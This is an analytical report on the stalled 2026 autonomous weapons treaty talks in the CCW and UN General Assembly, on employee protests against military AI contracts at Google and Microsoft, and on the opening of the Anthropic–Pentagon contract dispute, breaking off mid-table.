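The CCW has 128 parties, and by their custom a decision requires that none of them object. A government that dislikes a treaty therefore has several chances to stop it:

1. The parties have to adopt an agenda and confirm the rules of procedure before a meeting can formally begin.
2. The expert group needs a mandate, which expires on a set date. Unless everyone agrees to renew it, the talks end.
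3. The group needs consensus on its report, so any government can demand that a sentence come out.
4. The parties have to agree to a mandate for negotiating a treaty, including its aim and deadline.
5. They have to adopt the finished protocol by consensus, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it.

The CCW's parties do not vote, whereas in many other international bodies a majority can outvote an objector, at least on procedure. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office describes how consensus turned over time from an aspiration into a requirement "without which action is impossible". Løvold works with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and has reported on the talks in more detail than most newspapers.

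A government rarely has to use its veto openly, because the other delegations know it can and soften their proposals to keep it in the negotiations. This also makes it hard to assign responsibility afterwards, since several governments may be content to let one of them object.

Russia has also raised objections during the opening formalities. At the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings, delegates spent almost the whole first day on a dispute over the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Russia wanted observers such as NGOs to speak only once, at the end, and "in a nonpoliticized manner". The parties avoided a repeat in 2025 by holding a 31-minute meeting with no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They mainly adopted a report and set dates for the following year.

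### The General Assembly as a second route

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of any great power. The Assembly can ask for reports, convene its own talks, and open treaty negotiations that work by majority vote. But it can't order the CCW's parties to negotiate, and its resolutions don't oblige governments to give up a weapon.

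Austria led the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The earlier totals below come from UN voting records, and the committee vote of 29 October 2026 comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

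| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the CCW draft, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | — | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

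Around 160 governments voted in favour each year from 2023 to 2026, and they supported stronger action each time. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, and by 2026 almost as many wanted negotiations to start.

The United States moved in the opposite direction, supporting the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposing those of 2025 and 2026, when it voted with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. In September 2026 a senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months, Le Poidevin reported. But the US had already voted against the resolution in November 2025, which suggests that the change began earlier.

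The Assembly has also started to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons, including the targeting software that the coalition's treaty would leave out. At UN talks in Geneva in 2026, participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus, according to Arms Control Association (2026).

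### What the counts of supporting states measure

In the autumn of 2026, campaigners and reporters gave at least five different figures for the number of states in favour, mainly because they were counting different commitments.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | September 2026 | States ready to open negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| 98 | Middle of the November conference | States that backed a legally binding instrument there |
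| Over 100 | After the conference | States that had pushed for new law, in the Guardian's account |
| 130 | October 2026 | States that have ever declared support for a binding instrument, in or out of the CCW |
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | Votes for negotiations on "an instrument", binding or not |

The 76 governments in the lowest count had in some ways committed to the most, because they had accepted a particular text and said they were ready to begin. In August, when the count stood at just over 70, it included 66 of the 128 CCW parties, a bare majority, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The figure of 98 comes from the coalition's own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Swiss public broadcasting reported a consistent figure of "nearly 100".

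The vote of 163 is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty because an "instrument" can be a set of guidelines. A government could vote yes in New York in October and resist binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, and several almost certainly did.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious mandate. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version that still aimed at a protocol but allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The coalition wanted the one-year deadline and said governments should reject any mandate for less than a protocol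 because it would waste resources.

On 12 and 13 November, before the conference began, two annual meetings about the CCW's existing protocols on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had again made its consent depend on limits to what observers could say. It complained mainly about the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted a guarantee that the whole observer session would stop if any party called a statement political. Ireland objected that this amounted to a veto over what observers say, and the United States and Britain also criticised the conditions.

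On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates got around this by holding informal talks behind closed doors, excluding the EU and other observers. The exclusion angered some governments that haven't joined the CCW, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

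The United States had a different objection and proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, Foulkes (2026) reported in NPR's *Killer robots*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. According to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that the Americans were at least looking for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians were filibustering. Løvold puts more of the blame on the United States, and describes both governments as gradually weakening the text.

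European governments were divided. Ireland, Austria and Belgium were among the seven sponsors. According to Politico reporting relayed in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The Guardian listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Politico's account is more precise about France, whose proposal would have included some obligations. At least in public, China disagreed with the United States and Russia. The Guardian listed it with Iran, Ukraine and other European states as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol.

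A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the proposal then shrank, which is a good illustration of how consensus works.

| Time | What the text would have required |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
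| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument presumed to become one, then on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

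By 2 a.m. the majority had already given up the promise of a binding treaty. Russia reportedly still rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The parties adopted the final version at around 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts will draw up an instrument by consensus, under the laws of war, and report back in 2028.

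A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The old mandate ended in 2026, so without a new one the CCW would have had no talks on autonomous weapons. This gave Russia considerable leverage, because it appeared not to mind that outcome.

### Collapse or advance

The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, and campaigners outside the room told NPR that the outcome was a "nothing burger". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass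 might be half empty.

Most of this disagreement is about what to compare the outcome with. The conference failed by the standard of what some 98 governments had asked for that week, because it set no obligation to negotiate, no commitment to a treaty and no list of things to prohibit. It did go slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument". They now have to produce an instrument. The Swiss ministry described this as a mandate "to begin drafting", which is a fair reading of the new wording.

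A UN mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention five years later. Unlike that committee, the experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva were not told what kind of instrument to write. They could spend two years arguing over whether it is a treaty or a non-binding document, and any one government can prevent them from settling the question.

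The mandate at least preserves a draft that supporters could take elsewhere. But it also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028 before considering any other forum, as the coalition had warned. On balance, the campaigners' description seems more accurate than the Swiss one, though "collapse" is too strong, because the meeting extended the talks.

### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty argue first that the laws of war already cover these weapons. In their view, a new protocol would therefore either needlessly repeat the existing rules or wrongly forbid weapons that a careful commander could use lawfully.

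Treaty supporters answer that general rules leave too much undecided. The Red Cross argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will probably not know exactly who or what such a weapon will strike, and that existing law doesn't specify how much they need to know. Governments also banned blinding lasers and landmines even though general rules already existed. In the final days at Geneva, the majority offered a text that would mostly codify existing law, which should have been easy to accept for anyone who thinks that law is clear. Opponents could reply that codifying a rule fixes one interpretation of it for a technology that changes every few months. That worry is reasonable for detailed rules, but less so for a short protocol that requires human control in general terms.

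The second argument is that autonomy may save civilians. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States gave examples such as munitions that deactivate themselves and sensors that help commanders notice civilians. A machine can also hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Russia has made a similar point about operators who are tired or emotional. Human control does not guarantee restraint. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, according to NPR, and humans still control such drones remotely.

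But most of the benefits on the American list would still be possible under a two-tier treaty, because it would regulate these systems without banning them. The American argument is persuasive mainly against the clause that prohibits targeting people. The Red Cross shares the coalition's objection to such targeting on grounds of dignity. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that leaving such decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

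Opponents also complain that governments have not agreed on which weapons the treaty would cover. Until they do, a government's willingness to accept "a protocol" means little. China, for example, has proposed to prohibit only weapons that are fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign such a ban and keep all its drones.

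Defining autonomous weapons is difficult, but treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last. When they drafted the cluster munitions treaty, they argued over its scope until the final weeks, then exempted certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can detect and attack a single target. That exemption was a compromise on a similar question. Requiring a definition before negotiations start lets any one government block them indefinitely by rejecting every definition.

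The hardest objection to answer is that countries that show restraint give an advantage to those that don't. An army that gives up drones that can withstand jamming may lose battles to one that keeps them, and inspectors would have trouble detecting violations when banned and permitted drones differ only in their software. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has a good reason not to sign a treaty, even if it would prefer everyone to comply.

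Campaigners reply that the lead will not last. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build, including for criminal groups. If so, the great powers are protecting an advantage that they will soon share with militias, and they have an interest in slowing its spread. Campaigners also argue that treaties can restrain governments without perfect inspection, by making a weapon disreputable and by giving officers and lawyers a clear rule to cite. Both arguments have some merit, but neither would do much to reassure a government at war. Ukraine's reported willingness to accept a protocol is therefore notable, though a protocol that allowed its current drones would require little of it.

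### A treaty outside the CCW

If one government can always block agreement in the CCW, governments that want a treaty can negotiate one outside it. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. After the conference, Løvold concluded that serious governments would now have to look elsewhere.

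Governments could invite willing countries to a free-standing conference, as Canada did for landmines. They could use Article 8 of the CCW to call a conference by majority, although adopting a text might again require consensus. Or they could go to the General Assembly, which has bypassed a blocked consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also mandated the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

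More than 120 states voted for the nuclear ban, which took this route, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same gap if Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out. Its supporters hope it would still stigmatise the weapons, as the landmine treaty did for many years.

That precedent has become weaker. Swissinfo noted before the conference that several countries had withdrawn from the landmine treaty. They include Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia and decided they might need mines against it. The norm against mines held for about 25 years, while the treaty's members felt fairly safe. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, because armies already use these weapons in Ukraine, in the war that frightened those five governments.

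A separate treaty could still bind the many states that have no urgent need for these weapons, restrict exports, and give the great powers a text to join later. The coalition would also no longer need Russia's consent. The larger doubt is whether enough of the 98 governments would take part. France and Germany would be important to the treaty's credibility, but neither supported a purely binding one even inside the CCW.

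### The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, are a useful comparison because their declarations aren't binding and no country can block the others from signing. This removes the two features that opponents dislike. The summits also cover all military uses of AI, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks leave out.

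At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, according to Reuters, and the United States and China both declined. The text contained 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

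The great powers' reluctance to accept the non-binding A Coruña text suggests that the legal force of a treaty was not their only objection. Washington's refusal is especially awkward for its position in Geneva, where it proposed optional guidelines nine months later. It may have disliked this particular text or this group of countries, but its refusal gives other governments little reason to think that dropping binding rules would win its support. France and Germany relied on a similar hope of winning support when they argued for softer instruments.

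Because signing is optional, 35 governments could adopt the A Coruña principles without waiting for the rest. In the CCW, which works by consensus, 98 governments couldn't begin a negotiation. An opt-in process produces stronger commitments than a consensus process, but from fewer states. So far, neither has produced a binding rule for armies.

### How far the governments moved

Campaigners have the strongest claim to influence at the second of the five levels, getting an issue onto the official agenda. In 2012 there was no organised lobby on autonomous weapons. Within about a year of the coalition's founding, the weapons were on the agenda of the CCW, where they have remained. Others were also pressing for action, including Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator who called for a moratorium in the spring of 2013. But without the campaign, it is difficult to explain why diplomats would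 have taken up a weapon that hardly anyone had built.

Governments' stated positions have also changed, as the Assembly's increasingly firm resolutions show. The coalition probably contributed to this change by briefing many delegations and supporting regional conferences such as the one in Sierra Leone. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza also contributed by turning a speculative problem into a current one. Brazil's delegate in Geneva, for example, based an argument on the weapons already in use.

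There is still no binding written rule. Campaigners helped bring about the 11 principles of 2019, the experts' report and the new mandate, but a government can comply with all three and still build whatever it likes. Public pressure has been least effective on the governments whose consent matters most. Campaigners have no obvious way to influence the Russian government, and the United States stopped supporting even mild UN resolutions after a change of administration.

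There is no public evidence that any armed force has cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of the talks. The Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command the same autumn that US diplomats asked for five more years.

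## Employee campaigns against military contracts at Google and Microsoft

Treaty campaigners have to persuade governments to give up a technology, but employees of the companies that make it can try to withhold it. Withholding it works only if the company can't easily replace those employees and the military can't easily find another supplier.

An employee campaign may need only a few people if they are important enough to the company. Alex Turner, who campaigned against military contracts from inside Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) reasoned that AI teams depend on a few stars, so he might need only ten allies, or even one.

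### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video, and the results could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google supplied some of the software. When employees questioned the contract at a company-wide meeting, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. The Week's *Project Maven* reports that Google also assured staff that the work was for "non-offensive purposes" and used only open-source software available to any cloud customer.

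Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking the company to cancel its work on Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 had signed by 4 April 2018, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). A spokesman said most signatories had added their names before the company could explain the project, but this was a weak reply because the total later passed 4,000.

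The signatories argued partly from morality and partly from Google's own interests. They warned that Maven would damage its "ability to compete for talent", a somewhat credible warning because they were the kind of employees Google was competing for. They also anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, and answered that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its direct reach into billions of lives set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

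In May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*. Academics supported them in an open letter from the committee for robot arms control that had helped found Stop Killer Robots. Fortune (2018) reported that the academics saw "a dangerous alliance" between one country's military and an industry that holds data on people worldwide.

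Google then decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Later that year it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, a decision Turner attributes to the principles.

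The protest very probably caused this reversal. Google had defended Maven in April and gave it up within a few months, and no other reason for the change has come to light. Still, the employees had wanted Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, and the company said it would keep working with the military, as *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) notes. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that labelling objects in a video is not primarily meant to injure anyone.

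### Google's return to military work

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, so the Pentagon had many other potential contractors. The data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and the Pentagon has since made Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, a core military system with multi-year funding, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Officers now use the system to review possible targets.

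Google returned to defence work in stages. In 2022 it won a share of a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. Google instead removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, in an announcement that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote.

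According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still took on only work whose benefits substantially outweighed the harms. Turner objects that this isn't a principle, because a real one would bind Google beforehand and leave it no room to reconsider when offered a tempting contract.

Google's internal review still stopped some projects. On 11 February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had advanced. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. The reviewers could judge that project because they knew what it was for, but they can't judge the military uses of a general-purpose model when those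 uses are secret.

### The 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai

The Pentagon was by then demanding that AI suppliers accept all lawful uses of their models, and Anthropic was refusing. Some Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Turner focused on Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

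Turner also spent holiday time writing a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year if it had overridden that advice. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy officials, but Turner never received an assessment from them.

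On 27 April 2026 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter. Reports that day put the number of signatories at between 560 and just over 600, and the total later reached about 1,000. DeepMind staff organised the letter, and about two-fifths of the early signatories worked in the AI division, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 20 directors and vice presidents among the signatories.

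The employees asked Google to refuse all classified work, which went well beyond Anthropic's position of supplying the military but excluding two uses. Their reason was that classified networks have no connection to the internet, so Google could not see how the military used Gemini, its main AI model, or enforce any limits it had negotiated. A complete refusal was the only guarantee they could think of, though it would also have prevented the military from using Gemini for a lot of harmless classified paperwork.

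Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that same day, according to a person familiar with it quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter itself therefore came too late to have much effect, although employees had been lobbying management for two months.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows the military to use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement includes wording that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts consider this wording unenforceable. Google can't veto particular uses and has to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave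 at least some guarantee against mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it. It is hard to find any sign that employee pressure softened Google's terms.

### Why employees had less leverage than in 2018

Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs across the industry had left employees with less leverage. Companies want to spend money on AI instead of staff and think it may eventually replace some engineers, so they have less reason to fear resignations. A current DeepMind researcher also told Fortune that automation had made it harder for employees to put pressure on the company. This applies less to the most sought-after researchers, but few of them were ready to leave over the contract.

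Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon, and the DeepMind researcher said many employees still hadn't heard of the contract a week after the signing. In 2018 a petition could spread quickly among colleagues who already knew about the issue, whereas in 2026 Turner noted who had reacted with a heart to his messages in a discussion channel and approached them privately.

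Fear probably kept some employees quiet. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, told the BBC her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. She also said colleagues worried about retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian that an AI engineer in Britain has filed a legal claim alleging that Google dismissed them over protests about its work with the Israeli government.

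Google's competitors had also changed. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and both it and Anthropic then won Pentagon contracts worth $200 million, according to the AI Now Institute. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight. If Google had refused, it would have lost business to rivals and perhaps faced the same penalties as Anthropic, whereas in 2018 it had risked little more than a contract.

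Several people left. *Management has lost its moral compass* (Business Today, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who described himself as a pacifist, resigned in June and complained that nobody was debating the deal inside the company. Turner had already left, and the DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Liguori left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

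Jeff Dean left Google in August, and Pichai reportedly tried to keep him. Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to resign before Google signed the contract, when the company might have made concessions to keep him. Dean has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon, and the contract was more than three months old by August.

Some DeepMind staff in Britain are trying to form a union. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees would be eligible to vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google would have to respect the result. But a union that wins recognition this way in Britain normally gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over the company's choice of customers. The union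 could protect employees who speak out, which may matter more than any formal say over contracts.

### No Azure for Apartheid

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees and their supporters, wants the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military. Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service. The group's petition drew 1,527 employee signatures, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*.

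The Associated Press provided much of the campaigners' early evidence. It reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the military had more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers by July 2024. These figures didn't show how the military was using the technology. Protests continued for months, but Microsoft didn't cut any of its services to the military during that time.

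In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to Abraham (2025), one of the reporters, the army had used this archive to plan lethal air strikes and make arrests.

The protests then escalated. Employees and local activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and some protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired four employees in response. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that about a dozen employees were fired or arrested over the wider campaign.

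On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. An internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service. As far as Abraham knew, no other large American technology company had withdrawn a product from the Israeli army since the war began.

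No Azure for Apartheid claimed some of the credit. One of its organisers pointed out that the decision came less than a month after the sit-in, according to techyes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*. But the decision also came about seven weeks after the Guardian's report, so the timing fits either the sit-in or the report as the cause.

The services Microsoft cut off are better evidence. The protesters wanted it to end all its work for the Israeli military, but it ended only the kind of service the Guardian had described, for the unit the newspaper had named. If Microsoft had mainly been trying to placate its staff, it would probably have offered something broader or more symbolic. Smith also presented the decision as the enforcement of an old rule, telling employees that Microsoft did not provide technology for the "mass surveillance of civilians"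 anywhere, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*.

The reporting was probably the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision. Even AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, from a Quaker group that sympathises with the campaign, says the revelations "sparked" the decision, amid pressure from staff, shareholders and human rights groups. The protests may have persuaded Microsoft to investigate quickly and publish the result, since it could expect more office occupations if it did not, but this would be difficult to test without seeing the company's internal discussions. The Guardian's story also brought people to the demonstrations, which kept the story in the news.

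Microsoft changed its general rules the following year. *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew report for the news site Ynet, describes stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. Because these changes also apply to future customers, they could in time matter more than cutting off service to one unit. In August, the organisers told KIRO 7 that the company still had to end its relationship with the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

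### The case for working with the military

Hassabis defends the removal of the weapons pledge by saying the world has changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Several companies now offer frontier models, and he thinks American technology companies have a duty to help the country defend itself. He also argues that companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. After the April letter, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) attributes the defence of the contract to Kent Walker, the president of global affairs.

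Pentagon officials defend the agreements on grounds of speed and advantage. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they want an "AI-first fighting force" and say the agreements will help American forces make better decisions than their opponents in every type of warfare. On this view, engineers who withhold a model leave soldiers worse informed without preventing a war.

The wide availability of frontier models supports Hassabis less than it seems to. If the Pentagon can get similar systems from seven other suppliers, a refusal by Google would prevent very little military use, but it would also hardly leave the country undefended. The defence argument would be much stronger if Google had something nobody else could provide, but its employees would then also have far more power.

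Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies need military AI to compete with China, but argues that Google could supply it for some purposes and refuse others, as his own proposal would have allowed. But the Pentagon had just rejected a similar offer from Anthropic, so Google may not have had this option. Turner answers that even a company forced to sign could have lobbied Congress for legal limits.

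Hassabis also prefers influence from inside to formal oversight. Google had earlier refused to make DeepMind semi-independent, and he came to believe that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, while executives who take part in decisions can at least argue. Turner points out that Hassabis was in that position in 2026 and the agreement still contained no binding limits. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Turner thinks the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine.

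### Effects on companies and on governments

Employees clearly changed Google's conduct in 2018. The company gave up a contract, wrote a rule and declined to bid for a much larger contract. The rule lasted more than six years, but Google could delete it without anyone's approval, and did so once its leaders wanted defence work again. Microsoft's 2025 decision ended a specific service, and employees can claim some credit for it. The 2026 letter to Pichai has had no publicly visible effect.

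Neither government appears to have changed its conduct as the employees wanted. The Pentagon continued to analyse drone video with AI after losing Google, and Maven is now much larger than it was in 2018. Israel's Unit 8200 was planning to move some of its phone-call databases to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). Moving that much data is inconvenient, but it would allow the surveillance to continue.

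The Maven protest had one lasting effect on the Pentagon, though the protesters can't have intended it. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under pressure from employees, and that Dean's support for Anthropic had revived the worry. Some in the administration feared that Google would sign and then back out again. By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed up several other suppliers and insisted on terms that gave suppliers no veto. Both steps are ways to guard against an unreliable supplier, but officials had other reasons for wanting them, and no public evidence shows that the memory of Maven was among the causes.

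## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the QuitGPT boycott of 2026

Anthropic was already doing the kind of classified work that Google's employees wanted their company to avoid altogether. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

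The military's rules for using Claude were looser than the public's, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

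### From a contract negotiation to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the "all lawful uses" term into every contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general rule.

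Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI enabled practices that existing law "was not written to address", and a more capable model would make that problem worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

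The negotiations then collapsed within four days.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
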